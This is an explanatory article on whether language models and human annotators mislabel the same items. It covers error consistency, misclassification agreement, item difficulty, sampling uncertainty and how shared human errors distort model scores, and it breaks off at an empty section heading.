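# Do language models and human annotators make mistakes on the same items?

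## What it means for a person and a model to mislabel the same item

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw material, for example by marking whether a news article criticizes a city council, sorting survey answers into categories, or choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Social scientists count these labels to measure opinions and events, and AI developers use them to train and test their systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of it, because a researcher can give a model the same written instructions a human coder would get and have the labels back within minutes for a few dollars.

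Human annotators and language models both mislabel items, and many studies report how often each does. Whether they mislabel the same items is a separate question, and the answer affects how far a model can replace a human annotator.

An item is one thing that needs a label or an answer, such as a text, a question or a pair of replies. An annotator is the person or model that supplies it. Annotators may be experts (researchers or people with training in the subject), crowd workers (people recruited in large numbers, usually online, for small tasks) or language models. Human annotators differ a good deal among themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out that crowd workers tend to have less training and less reason to pay attention. In their comparison, crowd workers agreed with three doctoral researchers substantially less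 often than recent models did.

Researchers count mistakes against a gold label, the answer they treat as correct, which is itself a product of human judgement. For *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) made gold labels for 210 Spanish news articles about municipal debt. One author read every article and answered five questions about it. A second reader answered the same questions independently, and where the two differed, further authors joined in until they reached a consensus. The two readers agreed 91.4% of the time on whether an article criticised the municipal government. In the articles that contained criticism, they agreed only 72.7% of the time on who was making it, so discussion settled the gold label for more than a quarter of those articles.

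### When a different label is not a mistake

Two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation error from label variation by the annotators' reasons. An annotation error is a label assigned for an invalid reason, for instance because the annotator misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Label variation occurs when annotators give different labels to one item, each for a valid reason.

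Their own data contain a clear case of error. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence must be true, must be false or could be either. The premise was that some people had made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there, and the second sentence was that the Jesuits helped to convert them. One annotator labelled the second sentence both false and true, and the explanation for "true" had nothing to do with the passage. At least a month later, all four annotators, including the one who had written that explanation, rejected it.

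The Spanish articles provide an example of label variation. For one question, annotators had to identify who was criticising the municipality, and the possible answers included "a councillor from the governing party" and the names of the two main parties. If the critic is a councillor from the governing party and the article names his party, both "a councillor from the governing party" and the party's name are correct. Annotators could give only one answer, so two of them could disagree without either making a mistake.

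Errors are harder to separate from legitimate disagreement in practice. In another item from the inference data, the premise was that a newspaper preprint cost perhaps 5 or 6 cents, and the second sentence was that it cost up to $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three thought the reasoning was sound. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error because their rule follows the annotator's own later judgment. By that rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels on their 500 items were errors. After they removed these, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so much of the disagreement was legitimate. They had drawn the items from a set already known for disagreement, so the proportions would be different elsewhere.

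Annotators can disagree without either of them making a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concludes that its guidelines should have stated whether to mark explicit evaluations, implicit ones or both. Two people could follow such guidelines faithfully and still choose different labels. Some tasks may not have a single right answer for everyone, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a given task behaves as though it has one.

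Nakamura and colleagues observe that when a model's label differs from a human one, the model may be wrong, the human label may be wrong, or the text and the instructions may allow more than one reading. Counting mismatches does not distinguish these cases, which makes it harder to compare people with models.

### Four outcomes for one item

If we assume for now that the gold label is right, there are four possible outcomes when a person and a model label the same item: both are right, only the person is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong.

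For example, Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, asked 1,419 young Americans whether they would date a supporter of the other political party, and why. They sorted the written answers into 15 categories in four groups: unwilling, willing, willing under some condition, and other. The coding they agreed on served as the gold label. One respondent did not care about political parties and would date a Republican "as long as they have common sense". The gold label is "situationally dependent: non-political", because the respondent sets a condition that is not about politics. A hasty reader might notice only the indifference to parties and choose "willing: irrelevant", the category for people to whom politics does not matter. The labels in the table below are invented to show the possibilities for this answer.

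| Outcome | Person's label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Situationally dependent: non-political | Situationally dependent: non-political |
| Only the person wrong | Willing: irrelevant | Situationally dependent: non-political |
| Only the model wrong | Situationally dependent: non-political | Willing: irrelevant |
| Both wrong, same label | Willing: irrelevant | Willing: irrelevant |
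| Both wrong, different labels | Willing: irrelevant | Situationally dependent: political |

The table has five rows because a joint error, an item that both annotators get wrong, comes in two forms. If the person and the model choose different wrong labels, a researcher can at least see from the disagreement that the item needs checking, but if they choose the same wrong label, the item appears to be labeled correctly. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match. With 15 categories, 14 labels are wrong, so a match is more informative and suggests that something in the text or the instructions misled both annotators in the same way.

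### Why accuracy does not answer the question

Most comparisons of people and models measure only accuracy, the share of items on which an annotator matches the gold label. In the Spanish study, a recent example, Bermejo and colleagues gave their five questions to four GPT and Claude models, then among the leading commercial models, and to 146 participants at a Spanish university. The participants were nearly all undergraduates, received course credit and had to pass attention checks. All four models came closer to the gold labels than the participants did on every question, although the lead of GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest model, was not statistically significant on the question of who was making the criticism. GPT-3.5-turbo was roughly level with the better half of the participants, and the other three models were still ahead of them.

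Other evaluations have found similar results. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) lists several in which models matched or beat crowd workers and experts on structured classification, and one in which accuracy was far too low for dependable automation. But these results don't show whether models and people mislabeled the same items. If a person and a model each label 70 of 100 items correctly, their 30 errors could be on the same items, and the model would correctly label none of the items the person missed. With the same accuracy, they could instead have no errors in common, and at least one of them would be right on every item.

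The two student assistants who coded the dating survey fell between these extremes. They were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.65 and 0.66 against the gold labels on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. (The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.72.) Both assistants were right on 55.6% of the answers, only the first on 14%, only the second on 13%, and neither on 17%. So despite their similar accuracy, exactly one of them was right on more than a quarter of the answers. They were also both wrong more often than the roughly 9% expected if their errors were independent.

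Bermejo and colleagues provide more direct evidence by separating out the articles on which the makers of the gold labels had initially disagreed. The undergraduates did worse on these difficult articles, and so did the models, with two exceptions on the yes-or-no question about criticism. This weakly suggests that human and model errors are concentrated in the same group of articles, but a person and a model can both do badly on that group and still mislabel different articles.

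Their figures also show a difference in consistency. Two undergraduates who read the same article agreed on whether it contained criticism only 58% of the time, while a model given the same article twice repeated its answer in at least 97% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair because it involves two different people but only one model. Still, it means a model's mistakes are mostly stable, so asking it again will not average them out.

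*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the mistakes anyone might make on a task from those specific to the model. The method gives the model's instructions to two more people, who had no part in making the gold labels, and compares their error rate with the model's. If the people miss by one step on an ordered scale at rate *h* and the model does so at rate *m*, the method attributes a share *h*/(*h* + *m*) of the model's misses to the task. When both rates are 20%, it attributes half of the model's misses, or 10 percentage points, to the task's difficulty. This is a useful first estimate, but it depends only on the two rates, so it would still be 10 points if the people and the model had mislabeled entirely different items.

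### Two uses of a model labeller

Why the overlap matters depends on how the model is used. Much of the interest comes from AI training, where human supervisors judge a model's outputs and developers use those judgements to shape its behaviour. A model labeller can simulate such a supervisor in an experiment. In actual training, it can replace the supervisor or check the supervisor's labels.

Simulating human judges is attractive because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides. The judge is ultimately meant to be human, but in the experiments it was a weaker language model, which let the researchers run nine tasks and about five million model calls. The results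 apply to people to the extent that weak models fall for the same bad arguments as people do, and the researchers name studies with human judges as a next step.

A model can be a poor substitute for human annotators even when it agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to simulate crowd workers choosing between two chatbot replies. With one fixed prompt, GPT-4 matched human choices 65% of the time, compared with 66% between humans. But GPT-4's choices varied much less than people's. When the researchers trained chatbots on human choices, quality rose and then fell as training continued. When they used GPT-4's choices instead, quality never fell, which would have led a developer to train for far too long. The decline reappeared when the researchers varied the prompts and models to create 13 simulated annotators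 and reversed a quarter of the choices at random. Random reversals reproduce the amount of human inconsistency, but they don't concentrate the errors on the items that people find hard.

Models can also help check human labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the explanations annotators gave for their labels, and used the ratings to rank the labels from most to least doubtful. Of the top 100, 46 were real errors, compared with about 15 expected from a random pick and 47 when the ranking used fellow annotators' votes. Over the whole ranking, the annotators' votes were clearly better at identifying errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invent problems.

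A model that makes the same errors as people is useful for simulating a human supervisor in an experiment, since the simulation should reflect the mistakes a real supervisor would make. But the same overlap makes it a poor checker, because a model that misreads a survey answer the way a person did will confirm the mistake. Dubois and colleagues found a version of this trade-off. Their noisy, more humanlike simulator was the better guide to which training methods work, but GPT-4's steady labels produced a chatbot that people liked more. Human raters preferred the chatbot trained on the steady labels to a reference model 50% of the time, against 43% for the one trained on the noisy labels.

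The kind of error matters again when the trained model is more capable than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors, which is possible only where they don't copy the supervisors' errors. Future models trained on vast amounts of human writing may copy a person's errors more easily than a small model's, so the problem may be harder than these experiments suggest.

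## How the overlap between two annotators' errors is measured

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a news article criticises the city council. We again assume for now that the gold labels are correct. The person is wrong on 200 items, the model is wrong on 150, and both are wrong on 90 of the same items.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
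| Person right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

To judge whether 90 joint errors is a lot, we need to know how many would occur by chance. If the model's errors were unrelated to the person's, the model would be wrong on 15% of the items the person missed, the same rate as on the other items. That would be 30 of the 200 items, a third of the number observed.

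The table also shows that the model is wrong more often on items the person gets wrong. The model is wrong on 90 of those 200 items (45%), compared with 60 of the 800 items the person gets right (7.5%). This makes the model less useful for checking the person's work. It gives the right answer on 110 of the person's 200 mistakes, but would have done so on 170 if their errors were unrelated.

The simplest summary is the ratio of observed to expected joint errors, which is 3 here. A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent, and a ratio above 1 means they coincide more often than they would by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, uses a similar ratio to compare the flaws one model introduces with the flaws another fails to catch.

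### Error consistency

The standard measure in comparisons of people and machines is error consistency. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, devised it to find out whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. It reduces every answer to right or wrong and then applies Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

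Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two annotators are both right or both wrong. In the example, it is (740 + 90) / 1,000 = 0.83. Expected agreement is the share they would reach with the same accuracies if their errors were independent. Both would be right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the items and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, for a total of 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.41.

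A kappa of 0 means the overlap is what chance predicts, and 1 means the two annotators are wrong on exactly the same items. Negative values mean they share fewer errors than chance predicts. The name is a little misleading, since items both annotators get right also count as agreement. But once the two error rates are fixed, only the number of joint errors can change kappa. In the example, kappa equals the number of joint errors minus 30, divided by 145, so each additional joint error raises it by about 0.007.

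The overlap in the example is similar to that between the two student assistants who coded the dating survey, who had an error consistency of about 0.36.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive reading of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In their reading, the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and errs independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. If they differ in accuracy, kappa needs a correction to give that share, which is 37.5% in the example. A model that copied the person on 37.5% of items and was wrong on 12% of the others would produce the error rates above, 45% where the person is wrong and 7.5% where the person is right. The share gives a sense of how strong the link is, even if no copying takes place.

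### Limits set by accuracy

Kappa can't take every value between −1 and 1 in the example, because the two annotators make different numbers of errors. If the person were wrong on all 150 items the model got wrong, the two would still differ on the person's other 50 errors, so observed agreement would be 0.95 and kappa about 0.83. If they shared no errors, observed agreement would be 0.65 and kappa about −0.21. Geirhos and colleagues show that, in general, two annotators with accuracies *p* and *q* can agree on at most 1 − |*p* − *q*| of the items and must agree on at least |*p* + *q* − 1|.

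These limits distort comparisons between models of different accuracy. Suppose a newer model is wrong on only 50 of the 1,000 items, and the person is wrong on all 50. The overlap is as large as it can be, yet kappa is only about 0.35, lower than the 0.41 of the older model, which shares 60% of its errors with the person. A model that makes no mistakes scores exactly 0 against any person who makes some. Kappa could therefore fall over several generations of models only because they became more accurate, and a researcher tracking it could wrongly conclude that their errors were becoming less like human errors.

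The ratio of observed to expected joint errors ranks these two models in the opposite order. The newer model has 50 joint errors against an expected 10, a ratio of 5, while the older model has a ratio of 3. If a model is more accurate than the person, the highest possible ratio depends only on the person's error rate, and it is 5 for a person who is wrong 20% of the time. The ratio is therefore fairer for comparing good models with the same person, but it becomes unstable when a model makes very few errors.

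The limits also affect the best-known result obtained with error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and counted an answer as right if it named the shape. Ten people averaged 78% correct, while ResNet-50, a widely used image network, got 18%. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and the network. The researchers concluded that people and such networks very likely use different strategies. But with accuracies of 78% and 18%, kappa cannot rise above about 0.12. The low kappa therefore adds little to the difference in accuracy, which is already good evidence that the network judged the pictures differently, since it mostly went by texture.

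Klein and colleagues make the same criticism of a later and larger benchmark. They recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. Their rule of thumb for planning experiments is to aim for accuracies of around 75%, and no more than 90%. People labelling news articles or survey answers can rarely choose items to reach a target accuracy. When they can't, the full table of four outcomes is more useful than kappa alone, because a reader can compute any of these measures from it.

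### Whether the wrong labels match

Error consistency treats all joint errors alike, whether the two annotators chose the same wrong label or different ones. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed misclassification agreement to distinguish these cases. In their analogy, two students who miss the same multiple-choice question may have found it hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous.

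To compute misclassification agreement, a researcher keeps only the joint errors and calculates Cohen's kappa on the labels the person and the model chose. Suppose the 90 joint errors came from a task with four categories, and the two chose the same wrong label on 54 of them, or 60%. If both spread their labels evenly over the four categories, chance agreement would be 25%, and misclassification agreement would be (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47.

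The measure is uninformative on yes-or-no items. Two wrong answers to such an item always match, so the statistic equals 1 for any pair of annotators, or is undefined if all the joint errors have the same gold label. The problem is smaller with three categories. Annotators who picked at random between the two wrong labels would agree half the time, but the formula sets chance agreement at a third because it includes the gold label, which neither annotator can have chosen. They would score 0.25 even though their errors were unrelated. With 15 categories, as in the dating survey, the same calculation gives less than 0.01, so the problem is negligible.

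In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used both measures to compare 31 image-recognition models with people. The task had 16 object categories and 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and low contrast. They grouped the distorted images by how far each distortion lowered human accuracy, to compare people and models on images of similar difficulty. For almost all the models, two people were generally wrong on the same images more consistently than a person and the model were. The models were closer to people in which wrong labels they chose. On mildly distorted images, several models had nearly as much misclassification agreement with people as people had with one another. The researchers suggest that mild distortion creates "false leads", images that look like one particular wrong object to both people and models.

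High agreement on one measure did not always mean high agreement on the other. When the contrast was very low, people agreed closely on which images they could recognise but gave different wrong answers on the rest. Under another distortion, they agreed only modestly on which images were hard, but their agreement on the wrong label was unusually high. On undistorted images, people made too few errors for misclassification agreement to be informative.

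Convolutional networks, an older design, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mildly distorted images but less human-like errors on badly distorted ones. The overlap measured on a set of items of mixed difficulty therefore depends partly on how many of them are hard.

### Overlap from difficulty alone

The calculation that predicted 30 joint errors assumed that every item is equally hard. In most collections, some articles are plain and others are confusing. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 items are easy and 500 are hard. The person mislabels 5% of the easy items and 35% of the hard ones, while the model mislabels 2% and 28%. The totals are still 200 and 150 errors. Suppose also that the two annotators err independently within each group.

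| | Person's errors | Model's errors | Joint errors if independent within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy items | 25 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 500 hard items | 175 | 140 | 49 |
| All 1,000 items | 200 | 150 | 49.5 |

Differences in item difficulty alone raise the expected number of joint errors from 30 to about 50, and kappa from 0 to about 0.13. This happens even though the annotators share no misconception, because both tend to fail on the hard items.

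Software engineers worked out the theory in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that independently written programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would by chance, and the excess equals the variance in difficulty across inputs.

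For two different annotators, the excess is the covariance of their error rates, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. In the example, the person's error rate is 15 percentage points above or below its average, depending on the group, and the model's differs from its average by 13 points. The covariance is 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.0195, or 19.5 additional joint errors per 1,000 items.

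The covariance can also be negative. If the model's two error rates were swapped, so that it made more errors on the items the person finds easy than on those the person finds hard, the expected number of joint errors would fall to about 10, compared with the 30 expected from accuracy alone. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to negative covariance and showed that teams using different development methods can reduce simultaneous failures. A person and a model that have difficulty with different items would likewise make fewer joint errors.

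In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and collected about 350 answers per model to each question. The errors in a model's repeated answers to one question varied independently around that model's typical error on it. Across questions, however, the errors of single answers from two different models were strongly correlated (0.59), because the models tended to be far off on the same questions and in the same direction.

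Researchers partly choose how much of the overlap to attribute to item difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. Earlier work had found that models agreed far more than expected from their accuracies. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for differences in difficulty between questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

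But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide the excess overlap they were looking for. When they used only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, almost no excess remained, because a question that all of these models missed was rated as hard. As they added models from other companies, the excess among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any amount of overlap.

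The 1,000-item example shows how easily this can happen. The items could instead be divided into 800 on which both annotators are wrong 5% of the time and 200 on which the person is wrong 80% of the time and the model 55%. The person still makes 200 errors and the model 150, but independent annotators would now make exactly 90 joint errors, so difficulty appears to account for all of the overlap.

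People who guess on a yes-or-no question because it is too hard will be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 80% means that something is leading people to the wrong answer. It therefore helps to have several people outside the comparison label the same items. Their answers give an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on the two annotators being compared, and items that most of them get "wrong" deserve a closer look.

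### What the other 40 joint errors could mean

If we accept the division into 500 easy and 500 hard items, difficulty leaves about 40 of the 90 joint errors unexplained. One possible cause is that language models learn from text people wrote, so a model may reproduce a misconception the annotator shares or misinterpret the same misleading phrase. A second model may not expose such errors, because it was probably trained on similar text.

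Unclear instructions can have the same effect. If the guidelines don't specify whether quoting a critic counts as criticism, the person and the model may both choose the reading the researcher did not intend. There is a close parallel in programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs from the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of the 48 programs that passed a first screening, two or more failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

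The researchers traced many of these joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which 27 human programmers worked from the same specification and also failed together more often than expected by chance. The newer experiment shows that a flaw in shared instructions can cause joint failures even across different models, companies and programming languages. It did not test whether the agents and the human programmers failed on the same inputs.

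The third possibility is that the gold label is wrong. If the person and the model both answer correctly but the gold label is wrong, the table records a joint error. An audit of Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so faulty answers were not the main reason the models erred together. Faulty labels could matter much more in the labelling example, because at the same rate 55 of the 1,000 gold labels would be wrong, more than enough to account for 40 joint errors.

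Neither error consistency nor misclassification agreement can distinguish these three causes, because all of them tend to lead both annotators to the same wrong label. The practical way to distinguish them is to read the joint errors. A new expert who doesn't know the gold labels could go through the 90 in the example in about a day. Rewriting an unclear guideline and having the affected items labelled again would show how many of the errors came from the instructions.

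### Sampling uncertainty

Joint errors are rare even in fairly large samples, so estimates of overlap are less precise than estimates of accuracy. For years, researchers reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculate one with the bootstrap, a standard resampling method. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the original items, with some items repeated and others left out, and recalculates kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values form a confidence interval. The computer must draw the person's and the model's results for each item together, because kappa depends on how they are paired.

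The intervals are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that intervals still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items, and they recommend at least 1,000. In the example, the standard formula for kappa's sampling error gives an interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.49. With 200 items and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.25 to 0.58. Small samples also make the estimate too low on average when an annotator is very accurate, because some of the resamples contain no errors by that annotator and kappa is 0 in each of them.

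Small samples make it harder to separate difficulty from the other causes. With 100 items, the example's proportions would give 9 joint errors, while difficulty alone would produce 5 on average. Two annotators who erred independently within each difficulty group would still make 9 or more joint errors about 5% of the time. With 1,000 items, they would almost never reach the corresponding 90.

Misclassification agreement is estimated less precisely because it uses only the joint errors, meaning the items both annotators got wrong. In the four-category version of the example, the estimate of 0.47 is based on 90 joint errors and has an interval of about 0.33 to 0.60. If the study had started with 200 items, it would have only 18 joint errors, and the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.77.

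Klein and colleagues also describe a significance test. It simulates pairs of independent annotators with the observed accuracies and counts how often their kappa is at least as far from zero as the real pair's. A significant result is unlikely to be a coincidence, but because the simulation makes every item equally hard, differences in difficulty could still explain it.

Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to a published comparison of 52 image models with people. The main finding still held: people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with any model's. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have ranked second on error consistency.

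Resampling the items doesn't account for differences between people. Another person with the same 20% error rate might miss different items and share 60 errors with the model instead of 90, which would halve kappa to about 0.21. A study that compares a model with one annotator can therefore measure their overlap precisely and still be a poor guide to how the model compares with people in general.

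## Grading a model against human labels that contain errors

In the 1,000-item example, the gold labels came from neither the person nor the model. Most studies have no such third source. They treat the human labels as gold and report how often the model matches them. When a human label is wrong, a model loses credit for answering correctly and gains credit for making the same mistake. The score therefore depends on both how many errors the model makes and which of them it shares with the person.

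Human labels are wrong often enough to affect a model's measured performance. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used four language models to relabel samples from four datasets in which annotators had judged whether one text is factually consistent with another. In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the second text was "She is the nominee in 2016". The original label was "inconsistent". Two of the researchers re-examined every item on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either label. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

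### How shared errors enter the score

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, a paper they updated in April 2026, split a model's agreement with human labels into three parts:

R = aT + b + J

R is the share of items on which the model matches the human label, and T is its true accuracy, the share on which it matches the truth. The constants a and b depend only on the human error rate e and the number of possible labels K:

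a = (1 − e) − e / (K − 1)

b = e / (K − 1)

The formula assumes symmetric noise, meaning that the person is wrong with the same probability e whatever the true label is, and that each of the K − 1 wrong labels is equally likely.

The first two terms give the agreement under conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, the person's answer doesn't help predict the model's. The two answers can then match in two ways. Both may be right, with probability T(1 − e). Or the model may be wrong, with probability 1 − T, and the person may choose the same wrong label, with probability e / (K − 1). The total probability of a match is T(1 − e) + (1 − T)e / (K − 1), which rearranges to aT + b.

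J is the additional agreement that comes from the person and the model tending to give the same label to the same item. For items with a given true label, the proof splits the probability that both choose a particular label into two parts. The first is the product of their separate probabilities, which is how often they would both choose that label if they were independent. The second is the difference between the actual probability and that product. The products sum to aT + b, and the differences sum to J. Matches on both correct and wrong labels count towards J.

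In the 1,000-item example, e is 0.2 and K is 2, so a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. The model's true accuracy is 0.85. If its errors were independent of the person's, it would match 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 = 71% of the human labels. With 90 joint errors it matches 83%, so J is 0.12. On yes-or-no items with symmetric noise, J is also the numerator of error consistency. The same model could match from 65% to 95% of the human labels, depending on how many of its errors overlap with the person's.

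| Model | True accuracy | Joint errors | Agreement with human labels | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, no shared errors | 85% | 0 | 65% | −0.06 |
| Example model, independent errors | 85% | 30 | 71% | 0 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Example model, observed overlap | 85% | 90 | 83% | 0.12 |
| Example model, greatest possible overlap | 85% | 150 | 95% | 0.24 |
| Model that copies the human labels | 80% | 200 | 100% | 0.32 |

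A perfect model scores only 80% because it disagrees with all 200 of the person's wrong labels. A model that reproduces the human labels exactly scores 100%, although only 80% of its labels are correct. A researcher who sees only the agreement column would choose this model, the least accurate in the table.

### When the ranking of models survives

When models are graded against the same human labels, b is the same for all of them, so ranking them by agreement ranks them by aT + J. Suppose a second model is right on 90% of the items and its errors are independent of the person's. It matches 74% of the human labels and scores well below the example model's 83%. Because a is 0.6, its five-point lead in accuracy adds only three points of agreement. The example model could make up those three points with 45 joint errors instead of the 30 expected by chance.

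If J is about the same for all the models, their order is right even though their scores are wrong. There is some evidence that rankings often hold up. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, found that correcting wrong labels raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. The order of the models changed much less. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.90, so roughly 95% of pairs kept their order. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two new tests against an imperfect older one. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in accuracy between two tests was strongly biased only when the errors of just one of the tests were strongly correlated with the older test's. By analogy, the riskiest comparison is between a model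 trained to imitate the annotators and one that was not.

Cheng and colleagues rearrange their equation to show when a rise in agreement means a rise in accuracy:

rise in T = (rise in R − rise in J) / a

If the human labels stayed the same and were better than random guesses, accuracy has improved if agreement rose by more than J did. If J has not changed, the gain in accuracy is larger than the gain in agreement, because a is less than 1.

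They argue that J will rarely increase as models improve, since a better model makes fewer errors to share with the person. This must be true when accuracy is close to 100%. In the example, a model that is right on 95% of the items can have a J of at most 0.08, and a perfect model has a J of 0. The argument is weaker when a researcher tries many prompts and keeps the one whose answers best match the human labels, because a shared mistake improves the match as much as a correct answer does.

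Cheng and colleagues also tried to estimate J, using items that three trained annotators all labeled the same way. They treated that shared label as correct, measured the model's accuracy on those items, and attributed to J any agreement on the full set that this accuracy could not explain. For the best model on each of six tasks, the estimates ranged from about −0.12 to 0.005, which suggests that shared errors had not inflated the scores. But items on which all the annotators agree tend to be easy, so the method overstates accuracy and understates J. In one task, which involved sorting 109 business proposals into six categories, the model was right on 86% of the 50 unanimous items, and the estimate of J was −0.013. If its accuracy on all 109 were 76%, J would be about 0.065. All three annotators can also make the same mistake, and the method then counts a model that makes it too as correct.

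A stricter rule needs no assumption about J. Agreement and accuracy can differ only on items with a wrong human label, so they differ by at most the human error rate, e, and a rise in agreement of more than 2e always means a rise in accuracy. If the human error rate is 20%, agreement must rise by more than 40 points, which few comparisons will show. If it is 2%, a rise of just over 4 points is enough, so careful human labels make the problem manageable. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulations, 2% of the human labels were wrong and the simulated models copied these errors between 20% and 50% of the time. Picking whichever of ten options had the highest agreement still found the most accurate one in 96.7% of runs.

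### Human errors are not symmetric

Subtracting and adding back the products works for any pattern of human errors. Only the simplification to aT + b requires symmetric noise, and real annotators' errors are rarely symmetric. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 articles contain criticism, and a hurried annotator, who is more likely to overlook criticism than to imagine it, misses 150 of them and wrongly reports criticism in 50 of the other 700. The model has the same tendency, missing 100 and wrongly reporting 50. The annotator still makes 200 errors and the model 150. Even if their errors are independent within each group of articles, they will agree on about 76% of the items instead of 71%. The formula would include the difference in J, although the errors are conditionally independent.

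Human error rates also vary from item to item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed the inference labels that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, and found that the odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify the ambiguous items. Still, errors varied more between items than between annotators or labelling sessions. The equation still holds when items differ in difficulty, but J then includes the effect of those differences. In the version of the example with 500 easy and 500 hard items, difficulty alone raises J from 0 to about 0.04 and agreement from 71% to about 75%.

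A more basic problem is that T has no clear meaning when an item has several defensible labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On one task, judging whether comments were toxic, Mistral Small ranked seventh when scored on agreement with people who had to choose one label. It ranked first when people and models could mark every label they considered reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader under the first method, did 30% worse than Mistral Small under the second. People and models that considered both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable chose differently when they had to pick one, and the first method counted these differences against the model. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the labels raters considered reasonable cannot be determined from forced choices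 alone. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

### Corrections for known human error rates

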